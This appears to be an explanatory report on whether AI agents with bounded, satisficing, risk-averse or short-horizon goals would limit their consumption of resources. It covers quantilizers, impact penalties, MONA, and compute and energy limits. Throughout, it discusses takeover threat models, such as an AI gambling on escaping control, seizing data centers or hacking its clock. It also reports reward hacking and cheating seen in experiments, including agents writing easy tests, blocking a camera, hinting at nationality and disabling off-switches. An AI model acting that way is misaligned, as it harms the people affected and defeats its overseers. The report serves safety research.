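A finite goal does not limit consumption by itself, but it allows a very small penalty on resource use to do so. A penalty of one millionth of a point per unit of resources holds the machine with the finite goal to 1,000 units. Under the same penalty, a machine that earns a point for every paperclip and makes one from each unit still gains almost a whole point per unit, so it uses all the resources there are. Only a penalty above one point per unit, more than a million times as large, would stop it.

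A machine may limit its consumption even if its objective includes no penalty for using resources. Taking resources can be risky, because the owners may object and destroy the paperclips in the process. If each extra unit adds a one-in-a-million chance of that, the machine stops at 1,000 units, just as it would with an equivalent penalty. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a machine would dismantle the Earth to recount a million paperclips, since starting a fight with humanity seems more likely to make it fail than a miscount after thousands of checks. But the risk is much lower, and so limits consumption less, for the machines that people worry about most, which can take resources unnoticed or are too powerful for anyone to resist.

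### Settling for good enough

Another approach is to change how the machine chooses. A satisficer accepts any outcome that meets a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one with a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected number is nine, so it doesn't go on counting.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. Suppose it can rewrite its own code and hasn't yet met its target. It could work out a complicated plan for making paperclips, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and let that do the planning. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected score, so it does at least as well as a satisficer would. If rewriting its code is easier than working out the plan, the satisficer can reach its target more easily by becoming a maximizer.

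One commenter, BruceyB, describes a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and so expect 9, which means Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss. Another commenter replies that she could choose the best overall strategy at the start without rewriting herself, but then she is already behaving like a maximizer.

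Much of the argument in the comments is about what a satisficer is. If the threshold applies to the average number of paperclips, the agent would accept a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. This is absurd, since it would almost certainly end up with none. The natural fix is to count at most nine paperclips in any outcome and have the agent maximize the average of this capped count. This agent refuses the gamble, but it is a maximizer with a limited score, like the broom, and has the same reason to keep checking.

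Armstrong's title overstates his argument, which shows that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option for a satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. A plan to use the local workshop and a plan to strip the county of its steel may both meet the threshold, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. That depends on how it searches for plans. If it considers ordinary ones first, it will probably choose the workshop and stop searching. Several commenters add that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper, which could keep running after the satisficer has met its threshold. Soares similarly warns about systems with a limited task whose internal processes maximize something else, such as efficient use of memory.

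A later proposal, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, has agents aim for an exact expected value instead of a minimum. This removes the incentive Armstrong found in the widget-maker whose goal was exactly 15 widgets, because an agent with a target for the average gains nothing by suppressing fluctuations. But many plans, including wasteful ones, have the same average, so the agent again needs some other rule to choose among them.

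### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it crashes the market. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which lists the possible actions and how likely each one is to come from some trusted source, such as a competent person. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability:

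Q(a) = P(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

Here P(a) is the base probability of the action and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Suppose a factory manager might choose any of 1,000 plans with equal probability, and q is 1/100. The quantilizer keeps the ten best plans and picks one at random. The probability of each of those ten rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a hundred times higher. The definition in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers ties at the cutoff, which it splits in proportion to the base probabilities.

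No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The designers don't need to identify a harm for the bound to limit it, so the bound also covers variables they left out of the goal. If managers' plans for a million paperclips use 2 tonnes of steel on average, the quantilizer's plans use at most 200 tonnes on average. If one manager in a billion would strip the county of its resources, the chance that the quantilizer does so is at most one in 10 million. A maximizer would always choose that plan if it scored highest.

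Setting q to 1 gives pure imitation of the manager, and as q shrinks the quantilizer behaves more like a maximizer. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if designers limit how many times likelier the system can be than the manager to take any action, quantilizing gets the highest expected score that the limit allows.

The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately, with q at 1/100, can make a particular sequence of steps up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the bound is useless. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but then the designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. This is safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, but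 somebody has to supply a heap that is mostly sound, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a distribution would come from. A language model trained only to predict human writing might be a candidate, but reinforcement learning then moves the model, largely by design, away from what people would do.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this whole family of methods as a practical safeguard. It argues that optimizing less strongly restricts all of an agent's planning, and so reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. This objection is weak for paperclips, where an above-average factory manager is good enough, but serious for a task that no person can do. For example, if only one person in a trillion would find a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q at 1/100 would find it at most once in 10 billion attempts on average.

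### Putting a price on side effects

Impact penalties leave the agent a maximizer but charge it for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a second or two, but an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs. The designers have to choose a way of measuring distance and a baseline to measure it from, but they don't have to list vases or eggs.

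Relative reachability measures distance by the options an action destroys. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the baseline with how easily it can get there now, and it averages the losses. An earlier measure penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline, so after breaking one vase it could break a hundred more with no further penalty. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent in a small grid world had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or to the side. The older measure penalized both moves equally, and the agent took the shorter route by pushing the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side.

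The choice of baseline was just as important. If the baseline is the world at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes made by others. In a test with a sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. The agent did well in both tests with no penalty, so a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. The best general choice was to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

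Relative reachability counts only losses, which is a gap if the worry is about consumption. An agent that acquires a data center can usually reach more states than before. Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also charges for gains. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty for an action is the total change in how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

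penalty = λ × (sum of the changes, up or down) / (sum of the values after doing nothing)

Suppose the paperclip machine has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 20 and 30 if it did nothing. Accepting a one-day offer of 1,000 servers would raise these scores to 15, 30 and 45. The changes add up to 30, half of the total of 60. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' usual setting, the penalty for accepting is about a third of a point. If the servers would raise the machine's chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95%, it declines them. The penalty thus discourages the machine from acquiring resources even if nobody thought to list them.

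Turner and colleagues tried the method in five grid worlds, each with a different trap, such as a person to bump into or an off-switch to disable. An ordinary agent avoided two of the traps, and an agent using relative reachability avoided three. An agent using the full version of attainable utility preservation avoided all five, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make an agent careful. But when λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task. Finishing ended the episode, which destroyed the agent's ability to do anything else, and the penalty for that exceeded the reward.

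These worlds are very small, and the exact calculations are impractical in anything much larger. The penalty also does little to discourage the machine from taking resources that will remain available. If the offer of servers never expires, the machine could have them tomorrow anyway, so taking them today barely changes what it can achieve, and the penalty is close to zero apart from the money it spends. Similarly, a simpler version of the agent failed the off-switch test because it could still disable the switch a step later. The researchers addressed this by comparing what would happen after several steps of inaction. That works when an opportunity is about to pass, such as the last moment to disable a switch, but not when servers are always available to rent.

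Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the penalties usable with language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller models. As the agent works, the method raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a harmless one, which provably keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. In a text adventure game, an agent without the penalty committed ethical violations, such as lying or stealing, at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the agent's average reward fell only from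 54 to 49. The game had no option to do nothing, so the researchers used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. They acknowledge that finding a safe baseline can be hard, and that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Even a low rate of harm could include a single catastrophic action, such as taking over a country's power supply.

### Agents that stop when a test passes

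Today's agents mostly don't behave like the broom. A programming agent typically edits the code, runs the tests, and reports that it has finished when they pass. It could rerun them a thousand times in case a memory error had corrupted the result, but it doesn't. Young (2026) argues in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* that current models are satisficers, and that the sorcerer's apprentice scenario is "not bearing out empirically". Claude's first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis fits this, since it gave up too early.

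Training probably helps explain it. Suppose an extra round of checking raises an agent's success rate from 99.9% to 99.95%. It would take more than 20,000 attempts with the extra round, and as many without it, to tell reliably which worked better. A maximizer that calculates probabilities acts on a difference that small, but reinforcement learning works from noisy scores and may hardly register it. Even a slight penalty for long answers would outweigh it. However, checking helps much more on hard tasks, and a model could learn the habit there and carry it over to easy ones.

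Passing a test also differs as a goal from having a high probability of success, because once the test passes, the agent has nothing left to increase. This limits what the agent does afterward, but not the resources it uses before the test passes. The agent that spent $50,000 on a ledger had a finite task, but it kept going because the repair never succeeded. In terms of the formula, it was paying for attempts that had almost no chance of working, rather than for a slightly better chance of success.

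One commenter objects that some goals developers train for, such as being helpful, have no natural end point. Young answers that today's models are trained to be helpful and stop without trouble. The commenter replies that they stop mainly because they are not yet capable enough, as they lose track of long tasks and learn poorly from what happens during them. The commenter thinks a more capable model with the same values would maximize. This explanation has become harder to defend because agents can now work for days and still generally stop when they think they are done. But it isn't refuted, because few of these agents have had free access to large resources that they could use to make sure they were done.

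Another commenter thinks the question will matter less than it seems, because people won't limit themselves to finite requests. Sooner or later, someone will ask a capable system to take open-ended action in the world and make things go really well for them, and the system will have no test for whether it has finished.

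## Do diminishing returns, discounting and short horizons limit consumption?

An open-ended request does not necessarily lead to unlimited consumption. The agent may value each further gain less than the one before, value later gains less than earlier ones, or ignore everything after a certain date.

This line of thought began as a qualification of a stronger claim. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do certain things, such as acquire resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted the tendency. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this is less threatening when an AI might plausibly defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win a fight, and it also has less reason to start one. It would attack only if

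p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of cooperating

where p is its chance of success. Shulman suggested that people who can't build a reliably safe AI might still reduce the danger by building one whose demands are cheap to satisfy, and by credibly promising to satisfy them.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described a young AI that could try to escape and take over the universe, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance that people would catch it and shut it down. If it cooperated instead, it would get a modest reward. Its choice depends on how quickly the value it places on an outcome rises with the resources it gets.

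### Diminishing returns

Suppose that R units of resources are worth

value = R / (R + k)

The constant k is the amount of resources that gives the agent half the maximum possible value. If a failed gamble leaves it with nothing, the agent will gamble for everything only when its chance of success is greater than the value of what it already holds, measured as a fraction of that maximum.

| Resources held | Share of maximum value | Highest risk of failure it accepts |
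|---|---|---|
| k | 50% | 50% |
| 4k | 80% | 20% |
| 10k | 91% | 9% |
| 100k | 99% | 1% |

Salamon's AI would therefore cooperate for any guaranteed reward above 4k, however large the universe is. If k is 100 servers, a guaranteed 401 servers would be enough.

If an agent's value rises in proportion to its resources and it holds a millionth of everything, it will stake that on any gamble with better than a one-in-a-million chance of winning the rest, including one that fails 99.999% of the time. Diminishing returns prevent such gambles only if value levels off while the agent's resources are still small. If value is the square root of resources, for example, a millionth of the resources gives a thousandth of the value, and the agent still accepts gambles that fail 99.8% of the time.

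Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value resources in roughly this way. It recommends a different formula,

value = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how early the curve flattens. With α at 0.01, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, so it would take a sure $40 instead. Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, which works out at about 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for superintelligent labor. An AI that values resources in proportion would want more than half the universe.

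Under Forethought's formula, the AI's attitude to risk also stays the same as it gets richer, so it would make the same choice about a given bet at any level of wealth. Under R/(R + k), an agent that holds k refuses a coin flip that would win it 1.5k or lose it k, but accepts the same flip once it holds 10k.

Salamon and Forethought both accept that the deal fails if the AI is more confident that it can take control than that it will be paid. The limit is therefore weakest for the most powerful systems. Risk aversion could even favor taking control, because an AI in charge of the world faces less uncertainty, much like Armstrong's widget-maker with its private power supply. Forethought calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this effect.

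### Resources that are free and safe to take

These results concern gambles. Diminishing returns do not stop an agent that can take resources without risk or penalty, because another server never lowers the agent's value. Going from 10k to 1,000k raises that value from 0.91 to 0.999, so the agent consumes a hundred times as much for a gain of about 0.09. Even a slight penalty on resource use would stop it early, as it does for an agent with a finite goal.

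Forethought concedes that the AIs it describes would still prefer more resources to fewer. It says that AIs that don't care about acquiring resources at all would probably be better but may be extremely hard to create, because resources help with almost any goal and many training tasks reward getting them.

Very steep diminishing returns can make taking small amounts more attractive. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. It cooperates when α is 0.01, but it would steal if α were a little over seven times higher, because $10 would already give it most of what it could ever want. Diminishing returns are therefore a better defense against conquest than against consumption as a side effect, since an agent that would never risk a fight over the power grid might still use every idle server it could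 reach.

### Discounting

An agent can use its resources now or invest them and use more later. Suppose that invested resources grow by a factor G each month and that the agent counts next month's reward at a fraction γ of this month's. If value is proportional to resources, investing is better whenever

γ × G > 1

If resources double every month, G is 2, and the agent keeps investing unless next month's reward counts for less than half of this month's.

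Ordinary discounting is much less steep than that. Someone who discounts at 10% a year values next month's reward at about 99% of this month's. If an agent with the same discount rate doubles its resources every month for a year, it ends up with 4,096 times as much. It values using those resources in a year about 3,700 times as highly as using the original amount now. After that year, it will want to invest for another. With no end date, it never reaches a month when using its resources is better than doubling them, so it keeps expanding until its growth slows.

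An agent that discounts rewards by more than half for each month of delay would not expand, but it would also be useless for most long projects. It would value a cancer cure five years away at less than a billionth of a billionth of a cure today.

Discounting limits an AI's expansion much more when growth is slow. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, an agent with a 10% discount rate would rather use its resources now than invest them. The effect of discounting therefore depends as much on how fast robots and factories can multiply as on the AI's discount rate.

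An agent that discounts the future heavily might consume less in the end than a patient one, but it has a reason to use up existing resources sooner. Suppose a forest grows by 4% a year and the agent discounts future rewards by 10% a year. If it can sell any amount of timber at the same price, it does best by felling every tree now. The mathematician Colin Clark similarly showed in 1973 that hunting a slow-breeding species, such as a whale, to extinction could be the most profitable policy for its owner.

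Salamon considered an extreme case of a short horizon, an AI that resembles a laboratory rat pressing a lever for heroin. It cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take several seconds. But such an AI needs some measure of time. If the measure is a clock, the AI has a reason to hack it. If the designers build in a measure that is harder to tamper with, the AI might put all its effort into inventing a time machine so that it could return to the moments that count most.

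Discounting can also make an agent's preferences change over time. Suppose an agent values today's reward in full and any later day's reward at half, and its resources can grow by 50% a day. It prefers to use today's allowance today, because one unit now is worth more than 1.5 units at half value. But it wants to invest tomorrow's allowance, because tomorrow and the day after are discounted equally, so 1.5 units are worth more than one. When tomorrow comes, it will prefer to use that allowance immediately. To prevent this, it might set up a program today that commits all its future allowances to expansion.

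### Horizons

A horizon is a simpler limit. The agent counts results up to some date and ignores everything afterward. Suppose a day's work by one unit of capacity, such as a factory, can either produce one unit of output or add g units of new capacity. With T days left, the new capacity will produce about g × T units. Building more pays only if this is greater than the one unit the agent gave up, so it stops building when

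T = 1/g

If capacity can grow by 10% a day, the agent stops ten days before the end and spends the rest of the time producing.

| Horizon (days) | Days spent building | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none |
| 30 | 20 | 6.7 times |
| 100 | 90 | about 5,300 times |
| 365 | 355 | about 500 trillion times |

A ten-day horizon prevents expansion, while a one-year horizon has almost no effect, because physical limits would stop the agent long before the year ended. The right horizon therefore depends on the growth rate, which designers may not know in advance, especially if the agent can invent faster ways to build.

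An agent can grow very quickly by taking over existing capacity, because renting servers takes minutes while building a data center takes months. If it can expand its computing power by 10% a minute, it stops expanding only ten minutes before the end, which is 50 minutes into a one-hour horizon. The accounting agent did all its damage in less time than that. An agent with a fixed end date also has no reason to leave anything behind, so on the last day it would drain a reservoir to cool its machines slightly better.

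### Training for short horizons

Developers can't simply type a horizon into a language model, but they can choose how far ahead its training looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including rewards many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose crediting each action only with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

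MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is optimized over a horizon of one step, which is the same as a discount factor of zero. The overseer provides the foresight by estimating how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. Under ordinary training, an agent that rents extra servers on Monday and scores well on Friday learns to rent servers, but under MONA it learns to do so only if renting them looked sensible to the overseer on Monday.

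This would also fix the agent that kept its rented servers forever instead of using them. If it looked only one step ahead, it would solve the problem, because that earns 100 points and holding the servers earns five.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. In another setting, a model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then use the summary to decide on them. Ordinary training taught it to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA did not.

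In the remaining setting, a small grid world, the researchers varied the horizon. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the game. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed longer horizons to perform well, but even with a lot of error, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

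None of these experiments let an agent acquire resources, so they support the idea only indirectly. MONA also works only against plans that need several steps. An agent can rent 10,000 servers with a single command, and MONA offers no protection if the overseer mistakenly approves of it. A model trained one step at a time can still behave as if it were planning, just as a model trained to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes training's incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat.

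The drawback of MONA is that agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. The method might also make agents much worse at finding hard proofs, since many useful steps look pointless until the end. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the dangers limited, and present it as preparation for much stronger ones.

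Developers could recover some of the lost performance by basing approval on actual outcomes, but this brings the problem back. In the loan experiment, the trained model learned to hint at nationality again when approval depended on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world result and begins testing overseers that learn what to approve. It warns that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method is no different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

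### Many goals and many copies

Diminishing returns on one goal may not add up to diminishing returns overall. Suppose an agent has N separate goals, each worth R/(R + k), and divides its resources equally among them. Its total value is

N × R / (R + N × k)

This has the same shape as before, but k is N times larger. If one project reaches half its maximum value with 100 servers, a million such projects need 100 million servers to reach half their combined maximum. Well below that level, value is almost proportional to resources, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral when it gambles for more of them. An assistant that tries to help everyone on Earth with everything they want could be in this position even if each request is modest.

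Other goals do not have diminishing returns on any realistic scale. Salamon imagined AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a guaranteed trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI avoids risk. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers a 10% chance of getting the whole universe to that guaranteed trillionth. If n is far larger, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Salamon thought such an AI could be fairly cautious about conquest, since owning twice as much of the universe doesn't make it twice as good at physics experiments.

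Copies raise a similar problem, because a million copies that each care only about their own servers will together want as much as one agent with a million goals. Forethought recommends paying every copy separately, which would cost $100,000 a day for a million copies at 10 cents a day each. Copies that care about a shared total might also reason that a bet too risky for one copy is safe for all of them together, because the wins and losses average out. Forethought replies that, under its formula, an agent that rejects a bet once also rejects any number of independent repetitions. An attempt to seize the world is also unlikely to consist of independent bets.

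Short horizons do less to limit an agent's successors. An agent with a ten-day horizon has no reason to build a successor for what it could do a year from now, but it might start a program to help with this week's work and leave it running with no end date. Competition could also favor patient agents. If a million agents start with equal resources, and one reinvests everything and doubles its resources each month while the others don't grow, it will hold more than all the others combined after 20 months.

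### Which preferences does training produce?

These limits protect people only if AI systems have them. Some existing models become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average payout models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that the frontier models may be imitating human caution or may have learned caution in later training.

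This is far less caution than the proposals require. Even with the smaller of Forethought's two values of α, an AI would give up a 50% chance of $10 million for a sure $693,000, which is 86% less than the average payout.

Training can move models closer to the target. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if they had read them. In one test question, a model with $70,000 in the bank could take an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and would lose everything if its choice failed. The researchers wanted it to take the $28,000 gamble.

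They also changed the form of the questions, for example by having models act through a tool instead of picking an answer. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original kind of question. On the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The largest Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every favorable gamble in a test of how precisely it had learned the target. As a side effect, all four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which might discourage long-term expansion or encourage taking resources now.

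Nobody can safely test whether such caution would survive a real chance to take over the world. Forethought cites early experiments in which training AIs to be cautious with small sums carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical ones. The questions were hypothetical, though, and an AI already hiding its ambitions could give the expected answers. Forethought is optimistic mainly because AIs with many different goals, even one that wants only paperclips, would be fairly safe if they pursued those goals in a risk-averse way.

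Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Alex Mallen, applies Shulman's idea to AIs whose unintended wishes are easy to grant, such as a wish for high scores from a grader. Mallen compares these wishes to hunger, which makes people steal only when they have no honest way to eat. Developers would give the AI its score unless they caught it misbehaving, although it might then try less hard. They would first have to find out what the AI wanted, but when Mallen asked Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately giving models a fairly harmless wish of this kind, so that flawed rewards reinforce it instead of something worse.

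Mallen's main worry is an AI with mixed motives. If 90% of its motivation can be satisfied with few resources and 10% is ambitious, then once the first part is satisfied, the ambitious part determines what the AI does. Suppose nine tenths of an agent's value is R/(R + k), where R is the resources it holds, and the other tenth is its share of all the resources in the world. Once it holds 10k, it refuses any gamble that would leave it with either everything or nothing if the chance of failure is more than about 18%, because it would risk losing the value it already has. But if more resources are free and safe to take, the ambitious tenth gives it a reason to keep taking them until none are left.

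## How much compute, energy and money could an AI consume?

An AI system that takes whatever is free and safe to take will eventually run short of something. The first limit it reaches depends on how much it controls. An agent with a cloud account reaches its credit limit, while a company with plenty of credit still has to wait for chips and electricity. Waste heat is the last limit on Earth, and it would constrain only an industry thousands of times larger than today's.

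### Energy and heat

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors, and much of it powered computing other than AI. The agency expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity.

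*IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (E & M powernews, 2026) puts humanity's total energy use in 2025 at 655 exajoules, which is an average of about 21 terawatts (trillion watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of just over 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts. Data centers account for less than 0.3% of the total, taking 20 terawatts as a round figure.

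The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times the power people use. Human power use would reach that level in fewer than 13 doublings.

Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Fusion, nuclear fission and fossil fuels do add heat, which the planet has to radiate away. The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so

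new temperature = 255 × (1 + added heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

Here 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, is the Earth's effective temperature, at which a simple radiating body would give off as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. If machines added as much heat as the sun does, the bracket would equal two. The fourth root of two is about 1.19, so the effective temperature would rise by 48 °C to 303 kelvin. The surface might warm even more, because hotter air holds more water vapor, a greenhouse gas.

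The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 20 terawatts to each of three levels, and how much warming each level would eventually cause. It assumes that none of the energy comes from sunlight collected on the ground.

| Growth in energy use | 1,200 TW (0.6 °C) | 12,000 TW (6 °C) | 120,000 TW (48 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year, as in 2025 | 320 years | 500 years | 670 years |
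| 3% a year | 140 years | 220 years | 290 years |
| 10% a year | 43 years | 67 years | 91 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 9 years | 13 years |

The warming would lag behind the energy use because the oceans absorb so much heat. Even if an extra 120,000 terawatts all went into the oceans, they would take about a year and a half to warm by an average of one degree. With energy use doubling every year, the machines could commit the planet to lethal heat well before anyone felt it.

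The heat from human energy use currently raises the Earth's effective temperature by only about a hundredth of a degree. The Earth is gaining more than 20 times as much heat from the buildup of greenhouse gases. If AI's energy use started at the current level of data centers, it would have to double 21 times to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At the 14% annual growth that the IEA's projection implies, that would take a little over a century, and nobody has good reason to expect such growth to last that long.

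Self-replicating machines would face the same heat limit as any other industry. An AI system could get around that limit by moving its industry into space or by using sunlight on the ground. Solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover roughly a fifth of the world's land to supply 1,200 terawatts, so people might run short of farmland long before the planet overheated.

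### Chips, buildings and power lines

An AI system can copy itself in minutes, but every copy needs chips to run on. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that the amount of work OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. After a year at those rates, the agents' work would have grown about 4,000-fold, but the computing power sold each quarter would have grown only 2.5-fold. Use can grow that quickly only while it takes up a small share of the available chips.

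Adding capacity takes years. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026), an analyst at the IEA, plots the main bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

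Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The IEA calculates that they need to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centers require, because the supply has to be reliable and the load swings sharply. They also have to wait for turbines. Satellite images indicated that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building.

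These delays limit how much an AI system could suddenly consume. If one seized every data center on Earth tonight, it would seriously disrupt hospitals, banks and governments, but it would control only about 55 gigawatts. It could then divert the rest of the world's electricity, which is more than 50 times as much, but it would have no chips to use it on until factories made more.

A very capable AI system could shorten some of the delays. Planning rules and grid-connection queues slow construction, but a government could waive them or the system could ignore them. Casting and testing a large turbine would still take time. The two-to-six-year timescale reflects how the present economy works, so it is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about an economy run by robots.

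### Better methods instead of more chips

A system that can't get more chips can look for a method that needs fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

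Kaplan's data include Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the three models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, the later stage, can therefore add a lot without a better starting model, but it also takes compute, which these scores don't measure.

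If an AI system can find a better algorithm faster than it can build a new data center, it may never need the data center to finish a finite task, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. A more capable system therefore may not need much more hardware.

But greater efficiency often leads to more consumption. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. This is because people gave AI many more tasks, and much harder ones. Agentic and reasoning tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

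Research itself works in a similar way, because better researchers can make good use of more computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of about 2.1, which increases the benefit of each additional chip by the same factor. A company that was content with its supply of chips then has a reason to buy more. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

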